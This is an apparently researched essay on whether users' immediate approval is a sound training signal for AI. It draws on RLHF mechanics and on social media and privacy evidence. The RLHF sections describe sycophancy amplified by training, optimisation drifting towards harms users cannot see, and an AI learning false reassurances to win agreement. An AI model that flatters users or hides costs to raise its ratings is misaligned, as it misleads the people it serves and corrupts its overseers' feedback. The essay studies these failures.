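# Delayed recognition of harm and the reliability of user approval as a training signal for AI

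## How user approval trains an AI system and what it can miss

User approval is any sign that a person likes an AI system's output at the time, such as a thumbs-up or a choice of one reply over another. Companies that build AI assistants collect these signs, along with judgments from people they pay to compare replies, and use many of them in training. The assumption is that a reply people like usually serves them well. This is reasonable for a question about a spreadsheet formula, because the user finds out within seconds whether the answer works. It is less reliable for advice about a marriage, or for the habit of handing one's work to AI, where the effects take months or years to appear.

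Recommender systems, which choose what people see on video and social media sites, had the same problem earlier. Their designers first optimised for clicks, views and likes, and later recognised that these signals often diverged from users' longer-term interests. Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* and argue that chatbot training now repeats the mistake.

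### From a judgement to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a model of human judgements. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, developers take a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, and train it on example answers until it follows instructions. Second, people compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. Third, the assistant generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from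 the model they started with.

Paid raters do much of the judging, following written instructions. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent, so AI models now do part of the work. Outsiders do not know how the work is divided between people and AI models for the latest assistants. Users also rate replies with a thumbs up or down, and ChatGPT has shown some of them two replies side by side and asked which they prefer. Some companies only use this feedback to compare models, while others train on it, sometimes very directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for example, describes a chatbot whose developers rewarded replies for their predicted chance of earning a "Love" reaction.

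RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers can use a program to check whether an answer is right instead of relying on human approval. They still use human comparisons of replies for much of what no program can check, such as tone, how much to reassure someone, and whether to contradict them. A bad reply in these areas can go unnoticed for a long time.

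The standard reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula as a workable approximation and does not claim that human values are a single number or follow a logistic curve.

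The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change its predictions. A comparison can therefore indicate which reply was better, but not whether either was good. Lambert points out that the winning reply may just be the less incorrect of two incorrect ones.

### When the rating comes before the harm

An immediate rating is a person's judgement during or just after an interaction, before its consequences are known. A later judgement is the same person's evaluation of the same interaction or product after consequences have had time to appear. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that collects both. After a conversation about a holiday, for example, it prompts the user for a rating, then prompts them again when a related event occurs, such as the arrival of a booking confirmation.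 Standard training data contains only immediate ratings, and a paid rater who compares two replies to a stranger's question does not experience the consequences of either.

A considered preference is what a person would want after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them. Nobody can record this directly, and a person's later judgement is at best evidence of it. Recognition lag is the time between the start of a harm and when the people affected notice it and connect it to its cause.

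A rating can leave out a harm for three reasons, the simplest being that the harm has not happened yet. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which productivity rose at first while expertise gradually declined. Even a careful specialist rating a session in the first week could not have reported a loss that was still months away.

In other cases the harm has already begun, but the person has not noticed it or has not traced it to its cause. Denton and colleagues cite research in which chatbot users' views of their own personality shifted towards the traits the chatbot displayed, largely without the users noticing. Even when someone notices a decline, it is hard to attribute, because much else happens in their life over the same months. The paper makes that point about researchers who follow people over time, but it must apply even more to a single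 user, who has no comparison group. The paper is a perspective article that gathers other people's findings, and it does not measure how often unnoticed harm distorts ratings.

Finally, people sometimes see the cost at the time and act against their own judgement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host will move the bowl. A host who takes the eating as a sign of enjoyment refills it. The paper's mathematical model divides the user of an online platform into an impulsive self, which automatically moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking self, which decides only when the impulsive one does not. Engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, time spent and return visits, can rise either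 because the content has improved or because impulse now controls more of the decisions. In the model this happens even though the platform's only aim is the user's welfare.

Strictly speaking, recognition lags only when a harm has begun but people have not noticed it or traced it to its cause. Before a harm begins there is nothing to recognise, and someone acting against their own judgement, like the guest with the chips, already recognises the harm. These cases call for different remedies. Waiting helps when consequences are still to come, but it does little for people who will never connect an effect with its cause and who need evidence from outside their own experience. People acting against their own judgement can often say so at the time if someone asks them instead of only recording what they do.

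### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the mechanism. A user asks whether a business plan is ready for investors. Reply A praises it warmly. Reply B is friendly but points out two gaps. Each reply has an immediate benefit b and a later harm c, but the user counts only a share p of the harm when rating the reply. The rating is therefore b − pc, while the full value is b − c. Suppose p is 0.1, so the user counts a tenth of the harm.

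| Reply | Benefit b | Later cost c | Rating at p = 0.1 | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (praise) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.2 |
| B (gaps named) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.4 |

If we use the ratings as scores in the formula above, the difference of 0.21 means users prefer A about 55% of the time. Users who counted all the harm would choose A about 35% of the time. A's full value is below zero, so this user would have been better off with no reply. Comparisons between A and B could not reveal this, however many were made.

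The two ratings are equal when 0.8 − p = 0.5 − 0.1p, which gives p = 1/3. A gets the higher rating below that share and B above it, so users need to foresee just over a third of the harm to rank the replies correctly. In general, the threshold is A's extra benefit divided by its extra harm. If A's extra benefit nearly matched its extra harm, users would need to foresee almost all of the harm to rank the replies correctly, but a wrong ranking would do little damage.

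The value of p can be small because the harm has not happened yet, because the user has not noticed it, or because the user gives it little weight at the time. In each case the rating is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term "misweighting" for this kind of fault, in which the proxy and the true goal include the same factors but weight them differently.

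### Why more raters do not help

Ratings contain noise because people get tired, misread a sentence, or happen to be in a good mood. When such errors are independent and centred on the right answer, they cancel out as the number of ratings grows. Averaging does not remove bias, which pushes most judgements the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show that a shared bias remains in the average even if every rater judges independently. They suspect that distressing working conditions push raters towards replies that validate the user. They have not tested this, but the arithmetic holds for any shared error, including a failure to foresee later harm.

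In the invented example, a majority of 100 comparisons would favor the better reply, B, by chance about one time in eight. With 10,000 comparisons this would almost never happen, so the extra raters would only have made the developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

Ratings from a large number of people can also be less precise than the number of raters suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is illustrative, since nobody has measured it directly among RLHF raters.

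The result can change if raters differ in how much of the harm they count. Suppose half the raters in the example still counted a tenth of it, while the other half, perhaps people who had once pitched a weak plan themselves, counted all of it. Overall preference for A would drop to about 45%, and B would win.

### Why optimisation widens the gap

Ratings that undercount later costs would do limited damage if developers used them only to choose between two finished replies, but reinforcement learning changes the assistant in whatever direction raises the score. If a change to a reply adds 0.2 of immediate benefit and 1.0 of later cost, then with p at 0.1 the rating rises by 0.1 while the full value falls by 0.8. At that value of p, the score rises whenever the added benefit exceeds a tenth of the added cost, so training will tend to make such changes whenever they are available.

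The value of p also varies between replies. Two replies may both have b = 0.8 and c = 1.0, but if users notice a tenth of the cost in one and a fiftieth in the other, the ratings are 0.70 and 0.78. Among equally harmful replies, the search therefore settles on those whose costs are hardest to see, even if nobody intends it.

The size of the effect depends on λ, the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant near its starting point. In the idealised mathematics of RLHF, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If the assistant in the example began by giving A and B equally often, and λ were 0.1, the odds would move to about 8 to 1 in favour of A. A 55% preference among users would then produce an assistant that gives the worse reply 89% of the time, and the average full value of its replies would drop from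 0.10 to about −0.13.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied this amplification in the case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when this is not warranted. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT became notorious for it. They proved that optimisation increases agreement with a user's false belief when agreeing replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones, and that bias in raters' choices can produce this pattern even with unlimited data. To see how common the pattern is, they took questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they generated several replies to each question and kept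 the highest-scoring one, generating more replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

Optimisation strengthens whatever tendency the scores already have, so it is not harmful in itself. On most of these questions, the scores favoured the truth. But the experiment used factual mistakes, which a rater could check immediately. When a harm has not yet appeared, raters have less evidence, and there is less reason to expect their scores to favour the better answer.

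In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the extreme case, in which the proxy leaves out some valued things altogether. Resources in their model are limited, so optimisation can increase what the proxy includes by taking resources from what it omits. They prove that if optimisation settles at a stable point, every omitted thing ends up at its minimum. In their example, the value of a recommender system comes from advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy includes only the first two, total value rises for a while and then falls below where it began. Training in practice stops well short of that limit, and the early gains are real, which is part of why approval is such an attractive signal.

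Developers can check for over-optimisation by using a second reward model. Lambert describes an early experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised an assistant against one while tracking its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second. This check catches an assistant that exploits the quirks of a particular reward model, but it would miss a harm that the raters in both halves overlooked, because both reward models would be wrong in the same way.

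### Why a later judgement can also be wrong

The example stipulates the full value of each reply. In practice nobody knows that value, and a later judgement is another imperfect measurement of it. Sound advice can turn out badly by chance, and people may then rate it lower. Their preferences may also have changed. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists the drift of preferences during and after labelling among the reasons why the theory behind reward models fits people poorly. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Gebreegziabher and colleagues store both the earlier and the later rating and leave open which is correct. Whether the later rating deserves more weight depends partly on ethics and partly on what people remember. Someone looking back on reply A may count all of c but forget most of b, and so rate the reply too low.

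## Social media, where wide use came before doubt

Social networks spread for more than a decade before surveys showed that young people considered them mainly harmful. Friendster, MySpace and Facebook arrived in the early 2000s, and teenagers' social lives moved onto a few large platforms from the early 2010s. By 2020, more than half the world's people used social media. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Will Johnson, who runs the Harris Poll, give this history in The Salt Lake Tribune's *What does Gen Z really think about social media?* (2024). Phones sped up the later growth. The share of American teenagers with access to a smartphone rose from 73% to 95% in the three years to 2018, according to the Daily Herald. A company that took use as a sign of approval would have had little reason for concern in those years.

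### What teenagers say about others and about themselves

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has repeatedly asked Americans aged 13 to 17 whether social media has a mostly positive or a mostly negative effect on people their age. In 2018, slightly more chose positive than negative (World Economic Forum, 2018). By 2022, more chose negative. In autumn 2024, nearly half did, according to *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (Faverio, Anderson and Park, 2025). Pew also asked about the effect on the teenagers themselves, and WARC's *Social media hurts other people, not me, say US teens* gives the 2022 answers.

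| Survey | People their age: negative | People their age: positive | Themselves: negative | Themselves: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24% | 31% | – | – |
| 2022 | 32% | 24% | 9% | 32% |
| Autumn 2024 | 48% | 11% | 14% | 28% |

Pew surveyed different teenagers each time. A 13-year-old who answered in 2018 was about 19 by autumn 2024 and too old to take part. The surveys therefore show that opinion among teenagers changed, but not how the same people judged social media later.

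A system that collects only users' reports of their own experience would capture just the last two columns. In 2024, twice as many teenagers reported a benefit as a harm in those columns, so the system's developers could reasonably have concluded that the product was doing good. When asked about people their age, the same teenagers chose harm over benefit by more than four to one.

The two sets of answers don't have to conflict. If social media badly hurts one teenager in seven and makes little difference to most of the rest, an unaffected teenager can truthfully report little effect and still think the effect on the group is negative. Teenagers may also see harm in their friends that they miss in themselves, or get their view of other teenagers from the news. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

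Part of the gap comes from asking for an overall verdict. In the 2024 survey, 45% of teenagers said social media hurt the amount of sleep they got and 40% said it hurt their productivity, but only 14% called its effect on them mostly negative. A year later, Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026), in *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, asked 1,458 teenagers about each platform separately. About seven in ten users of each platform called their experience mostly positive, and 3% called it mostly negative. Yet 37% of TikTok users said they lost sleep because of the app, and 28% said they spent too much time on it. Among parents of TikTok users, 44% thought their child spent too much time on it. These teenagers already knew about a harm that their overall rating did not show, so a narrower question could have revealed it immediately.

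### Wishing a platform had never existed

Haidt and Johnson asked 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27 which products they wished nobody had invented. Half chose X, formerly Twitter, 47% chose TikTok, 43% Snapchat, 37% Facebook and 34% Instagram. Only 21% chose the smartphone, 17% Netflix and 15% YouTube, so hostility to screens alone doesn't explain the answers. Yet 52% said social media had benefited their own lives, while 29% said it had hurt them.

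These answers are weaker evidence of regret than they may seem. The percentages cover all respondents, and someone who never used X can still wish it had never been invented. Haidt is also a leading critic of social media, and the answers may depend heavily on wording. Only 17% of his respondents wished the internet itself had never been invented, while ZME Science describes a British survey in which almost half of people aged 16 to 21 said they would prefer to be young in a world without it. The surveys covered different countries and age groups, but they also asked different questions, and a person may be glad the internet exists and still wish they had grown up before it.

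A Harris Poll from March 2026 suggests that approval may also have fallen because the product got worse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gen Z is already nostalgic for TikTok*, reports that 79% of the app's Gen Z users miss its early days and 60% trust it less than they used to. When asked what they miss, 41% mentioned having fewer ads and brands, and 34% mentioned raw, unfiltered content. These users may have been right to like TikTok in 2020 and right to like it less now, in which case their change of mind is not evidence that their earlier ratings were wrong.

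### Paying people to leave Facebook

People can express a wish without giving anything up, and those who have used a platform for years may not know what life without it would be like. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election, and compared them with users who had not received the offer.

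People who left Facebook spent less time online. They watched more television alone, but saw more of their friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their self-reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 54th percentile. After the four weeks, they used Facebook considerably less than the comparison group and put a lower price on it.

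This is the closest evidence here to a later judgement, because the researchers could compare people's valuations before and after the break. It suggests that the experience of going without changed people's minds. They might have learned nothing from another four weeks of ordinary use, since they would still have had nothing to compare it with.

But the change was only partial. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in a chapter of Helliwell, Layard and colleagues' *World Happiness Report 2026*, emphasises that after a happier month without Facebook, people still wanted a significant sum to stay off it for another. Habit could explain this. The people who left also knew less about the news, so they may reasonably have preferred being informed to being slightly happier. Another possibility is that their friends were still on Facebook, so anyone who stayed away would have done so alone.

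### The price of quitting alone and of quitting together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested how much other people's use matters. In the summer of 2023, they asked US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under different conditions. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

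The researchers asked each student to choose between deactivating for a given sum and staying, and repeated this with different sums until they had narrowed the student's price to a range of $20. A computer would then draw a random offer, and only students whose price was below it could be invited to deactivate for that amount. This gives people a reason to answer honestly, because naming too high a price may lose them a deal they would have liked, and naming a low one doesn't raise the payment.

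First, students said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts while everyone else at their university stayed. Next, they said how much they would need if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students to deactivate for money. Finally, they chose between leaving things as they were and having all participating students deactivate, including themselves. Those who preferred that everyone deactivate then indicated how much money they would give up to make that happen.

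| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others have also been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

On average, then, users wanted money to leave on their own but would have paid for everyone to leave together. Valuations varied considerably. The median Instagram user still valued keeping the platform at $10, while the median TikTok user would have paid $10 to be rid of it. Non-users would also have paid to remove the platforms, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

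To see why this is rational, write u(1, X) for a person's well-being when they use the platform and a share X of other people do too, and u(0, X) for their well-being when they stay off it while the others remain. Well-being when nobody uses the platform is u(0, 0), which Bursztyn and colleagues set to zero. The experiment measured two different quantities:

Value of using it, given that others do = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

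Value of its existing at all = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

The average TikTok user values being on the platform at $55 compared with quitting alone, but at −$24 compared with nobody using it. If nobody using it counts as zero, being on TikTok is worth −$24 and being the one person left out is worth −$79. The last figure is only indicative, because the researchers used a wider scale for the last question than for the first. Users stay on TikTok because being left out is worse, though they would prefer that nobody used it, which no one can achieve by quitting alone. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, and it can arise without weakness of will or any mistake about the consequences.

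Individual ratings cannot capture this preference because each user takes everyone else's behaviour as given. A user who rates TikTok highly is comparing it with being left out, and the rating is accurate for that comparison. A company can even raise its product's measured value by making life worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone, which may increase iPhone sales by attaching a stigma to not having one.

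Waiting would not correct the rating either. These students already knew they would prefer everyone to quit, and a year later they could truthfully rate their own use just as highly. The question would have to change from "Was this good for you?" to "Would you rather that nobody had it?" AI assistants could create a similar trap. A student who uses one for essays because classmates do might rate every reply highly and still prefer that the whole class write unaided.

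Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether students simply dislike technology companies, or other people's phone habits, by running the same experiment with navigation apps. Students placed a large positive value on those apps existing, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports why people keep using a platform they would like to see gone. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users.

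The experiment has important weaknesses. No mass deactivation took place, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and the researchers concede that their instructions came close to deception. However, participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. Selection is a bigger problem, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, below the headline figure but still close to half.

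For TikTok, the measured size of the trap also depends on the question asked. When money was at stake, 60% of its users chose mass deactivation, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The deactivation covered only their own university and lasted four weeks, so some students may have wanted just a break.

### Whether social media harms adolescents

If social media does not harm teenagers, Pew's figures show a growing misconception rather than a delay in recognizing harm. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they are answering different questions. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough*, treat two questions separately. They conclude that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents, and that its rapid adoption in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness in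 many Western countries.

They base this on seven lines of evidence, including internal company documents, studies that follow people over time, and experiments in which people cut down their use. Two of the seven are surveys, one of young people and the other of parents, teachers and clinicians. These two can't help establish whether the opinions in Pew's surveys are correct, because their results are opinions of the same kind.

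Some other evidence is harder to dismiss. Helliwell and colleagues' report draws on a 2022 survey of more than 270,000 students aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls in Western Europe who used social media for over seven hours a day rated their lives almost a full point lower, on a ten-point scale, than girls who used it for less than an hour. Unhappy teenagers may turn to social media more, which would produce the same pattern. In another chapter, Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy try to address this problem with data on local internet speed, which affects how much people go online but should not otherwise affect their mood. They find that internet use has a strongly negative effect on well-being for Gen Z and almost no effect for people now in middle age. However, their measure covers all internet use, not just social media, and fast connections may come with other local differences that affect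 well-being.

The differences between regions are hard to reconcile with a simple account of harm. Teenagers use social media in similar ways across the world, but young people's well-being has fallen only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Latin America combines heavy use with high youth well-being. Among boys outside Western Europe, well-being was essentially the same for the heaviest and lightest users. Other influences also look larger. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, having a strong rather than a weak sense of belonging at school was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as the gain associated with low rather than high social media use.

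Clinical experience gives some support to a middle position. Jacqueline Nesi, a psychologist at Brown University, thinks a small number of people use social media so heavily that it seriously impairs their lives, but that "addiction" is the wrong word for the great majority. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an opinion piece against the jury verdicts that held Meta and YouTube liable that year, quotes her. Her view is compatible with a small average effect, since severe harm to a few people barely changes the average. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* recounts an argument that even an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would consider trivial, could add up to substantial harm across the millions of young people who use social media.

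Expert summaries do not settle whether social media harms adolescents' mental health. For the *World Happiness Report*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski examined three prominent reports on the subject. The reports cited similar kinds of research but shared less than 1% of their sources, and they reached different conclusions. A reader who relied on any one of them would have seen only a small part of the evidence.

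The case that social media harms heavy users, especially girls in some Western countries, seems fairly strong, but the case that it caused most of the decline in young people's well-being is much weaker. Helliwell and colleagues describe heavy use as an important part of the explanation in some countries, but not all of it. If this is right, many of the 58% of teenagers who told Pew in 2024 that social media had neither a positive nor a negative effect on them may have been correct.

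### Recognition or news coverage

Even where the harm is real, teenagers may have changed their minds for other reasons, such as news coverage. Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, which argues that phones and social media have damaged young people's mental health, came out in 2024, between Pew's two most recent surveys of teenagers' views about their peers. News coverage is mostly about other people, and teenagers' views changed more about their peers than about themselves. Between 2022 and 2024, the share who thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose by 16 percentage points, while the share who thought it had a mostly negative effect on themselves rose by 5.

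The share of teenagers reporting particular bad experiences with social media hardly changed over the same two years. These experiences were feeling overwhelmed by drama, pressured to post popular content, excluded by friends or worse about their own lives. But fewer teenagers reported benefits. The share who said social media made them feel they had people to support them through tough times fell from 67% to 52%. Teenagers may have come to see familiar experiences as part of a larger harm, benefited less from social media, or absorbed a more negative public mood, but they don't seem to have been discovering new harms.

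News coverage can also help teenagers recognise a real harm. A teenager who reads that late-night scrolling cuts into sleep may connect it with their own tiredness for the first time. But exaggerated coverage could shift the survey answers just as much. To tell recognition from the effect of exaggeration, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over time and measure their sleep or mental health independently of their opinions. If the teenagers were recognising a real harm, the views of those who suffered most should change most, whereas a general change in mood would shift everyone's views about equally.

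The existing data allow only a rough version of this comparison. In Pew's 2024 survey, 25% of girls and 14% of boys said social media hurt their mental health. In the 47-country survey, heavy use was associated with a larger drop in life satisfaction among girls than among boys. Girls' accounts therefore agree with a measure that did not rely on them to identify a cause. This is some evidence that they are noticing a real effect, but it cannot explain why opinion worsened so quickly after 2022.

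## Privacy, where users could not see the harm

Privacy is the clearest case of a harm that begins without the people affected noticing. Teenagers who lose sleep to an app can feel tired, but people who lose control of their personal data often notice nothing, because the misuse happens on computers they never see and its effects can look like ordinary advertising or bad luck.

### What people agreed to in the Cambridge Analytica case

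Cambridge Analytica was a consulting firm that used Facebook data to profile American voters. The *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Phillips and issued by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2019, explains how the firm got the data. The firm had learned of research showing that people's personalities could be predicted from the public pages they "liked" on Facebook. In June 2014 its affiliate, SCL Elections, signed an agreement with the company of Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher who already had a Facebook app. At the time, Facebook allowed apps to collect data about their users' friends as well as the users themselves. It had announced that it would end this but gave existing apps another year, so Kogan's app could still collect friends' data, which a new app could not.

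That summer, a survey company recruited Americans to answer questions and give the app access to their Facebook data for a few dollars. Half initially refused access. Cambridge Analytica and Kogan then added a promise that the app would not download "your name or any other identifiable information". The app did take each person's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile, along with their gender, birth date, city, likes and list of friends. It took much the same data about the friends, including their names. Kogan used the survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone, then used it to score the friends, who had not taken the survey. Cambridge Analytica matched the scores with voter records.

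Between 250,000 and 270,000 people authorised the app, and it collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. For each person who agreed, the app collected data on at least 185 others who were given no choice. Ratings from the app's users would have come from less than 1% of the people affected, no matter how honest the ratings were or how late they were collected.

A careful user could have known that the app would collect their likes and demographic details, but not that it would take their ID, because users were told it wouldn't. They also had little reason to expect a political firm to attach a personality score to their voter record. The people who refused at first were right to be wary, but the firm responded by changing the wording rather than the data collection. The FTC inferred that the promise not to take IDs changed many people's decisions. An AI system trained to win agreement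 could also learn to give false reassurances, since they can raise approval as much as true ones.

| Date | Event | Time since collection |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2014 | The app collects data on a large scale | – |
| December 2015 | News reports appear, and Facebook demands that the data be deleted | About 1½ years |
| Early 2018 | The public scandal breaks, and the firm files for bankruptcy in May | Nearly 4 years |
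| July 2019 | The FTC announces a $5 billion penalty for Facebook | About 5 years |
| December 2019 | The FTC rules that Cambridge Analytica deceived users | Almost 5½ years |

Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) dates the scandal to 2018, but newspapers had reported Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data more than two years earlier, so secrecy explains only the first part of the delay in recognising the harm. Readers of the 2015 reports probably could not tell whether the data included their own. Kogan and SCL Elections assured Facebook that they had deleted the data, but when the FTC ruled, other people or organisations still held some of it, or models built from it.

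The FTC decided the case on undisputed facts because the bankrupt firm never responded. It found that the firm had deceived people, and did not need to decide whether the profiles had changed anyone's vote. The lag of nearly four years is therefore how long the public took to recognise that data had been misused. The effects of that misuse remain uncertain.

### How Facebook users' disclosures changed

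In *Silent Listeners*, Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti (2012) followed 5,076 members of Carnegie Mellon University's Facebook network from 2005 to 2011, most of them undergraduates at the start. Each year the researchers used an account with no friends to record what these people showed to everyone else in the network. Unlike Pew's surveys of teenagers, the study tracked the same people for years, but it recorded their behaviour, not their opinions.

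| Shown to the whole network | 2005 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 86% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Phone number | 34% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| High school | 86% | 22% | 39% | 41% |
| Hometown | 79% | 14% | 33% | 41% |
| Favourite music | 67% | 14% | 37% | 36% |

The fall up to 2009 does not prove that people regretted their earlier openness, although it looks like they were learning to be careful. Facebook was a site for students in 2005 and later opened to everyone, including employers and parents. The same people were also growing older and looking for jobs. Sharing a birth date may have been reasonable when the audience was fellow students and stopped being reasonable after these changes.

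The rise in 2010 has a different cause. In December 2009 Facebook introduced new privacy settings, and in April 2010 it began turning hometowns, schools and interests into links to public pages. Its screen offered users "Link All" and "Ask Me Later", but no option to refuse. Disclosure rose for the items Facebook converted, while birth dates, which it did not convert, became even less visible. The rise was therefore an effect of Facebook's design, not evidence that users had grown more comfortable with disclosure.

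Meanwhile, people were probably telling their friends more. Facebook said in 2011 that the amount of information the average user shared was doubling every year. Whatever users shared with friends also reached Facebook and often outside apps, all of which Stutzman and colleagues call "silent listeners". Their evidence that people shared more with friends comes from other surveys and company statements, so it is weaker than their evidence about public profiles. Still, the two trends together suggest that users guarded their data against the public, an audience they could picture, while giving more of it to Facebook and outside apps, which they had forgotten were also receiving it.

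### Why people who worry about privacy still give data away

The privacy paradox is the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. *How Americans Feel About Sharing Their Data With AI* gives a recent example. It is a survey of 1,009 US adults by Cloaked, a company with a commercial interest in privacy. Respondents distrusted AI platforms with their data, and more than half had opted out of some data collection, tracking or targeted advertising, but nearly all kept using the same apps.

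Some people must care less about privacy than they say. It is easy to express worry in a survey, and someone who keeps using an app may have weighed the risk and decided that the convenience is worth it, in which case their approval is accurate. But this does not explain the early refusals in the Cambridge Analytica case, where half of the people who could protect their data by giving up a few dollars did so. The Carnegie Mellon users also hid their birth dates once they had reason to.

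Another explanation is that people do not know what happens to their data. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 regular chatbot users in the UK in mid-2024. About 54% did not know that companies could use their inputs to improve a model, and 76% were unsure whether they could opt out. Feeling more in control of their data can also lead people to disclose more sensitive information to strangers, according to experiments cited by Stutzman and colleagues. Detailed settings for what friends can see may therefore make people more open with the company that runs the site, although the Facebook study could not test this directly.

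People may also know about the risk but think they can do nothing about it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six leading AI developers and found that all six train on users' conversations. Switching from one of these developers to another would not by itself solve the problem, though some let users opt out. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), researchers interviewed 18 women who had asked AI about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen believed that a company would probably keep copies of their data even if they deleted it, which would give them little reason to delete it.

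If people are ignorant of what happens to their data, telling them should change their behaviour. If they are resigned, telling them should change little until they also have a usable alternative. If they don't much care, neither the information nor the alternative should make a difference. Asking people what they would do is a poor test of these explanations. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) said they would not give a chatbot access to their email or search history even for a free subscription worth $200 a month, but the paradox is that such statements often fail to predict behaviour.

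Low concern probably explains some of the gap, but ignorance and resignation seem to explain much of it, because people often protected themselves when they could see their audience and refusing was easy. A developer who looks only at ratings and return visits cannot tell unconcerned users from uninformed or resigned ones, since all three can give the same helpful answer a thumbs-up.

### The protest against Facebook's News Feed

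Users can also object strongly to something they soon accept. On September 5, 2006, Facebook introduced News Feed, which put friends' latest activity on each user's home page. Until then, people had to visit a friend's profile to discover that, say, a relationship had ended. Within days, one protest group had over 711,000 members, according to The Dartmouth's *Facebook changes spark controversy* (2006). That was roughly 8% of Facebook's membership of about 9 million at the time.

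News Feed itself helped the protest grow. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed out that the feed told people whenever a friend joined a protest group, the student newspaper Pepperdine Graphic reported. He also apologised, and the company added controls over what the feed could show. About two years later, the blog post *Facebook Stalking* said it was hard to imagine Facebook without the feed.

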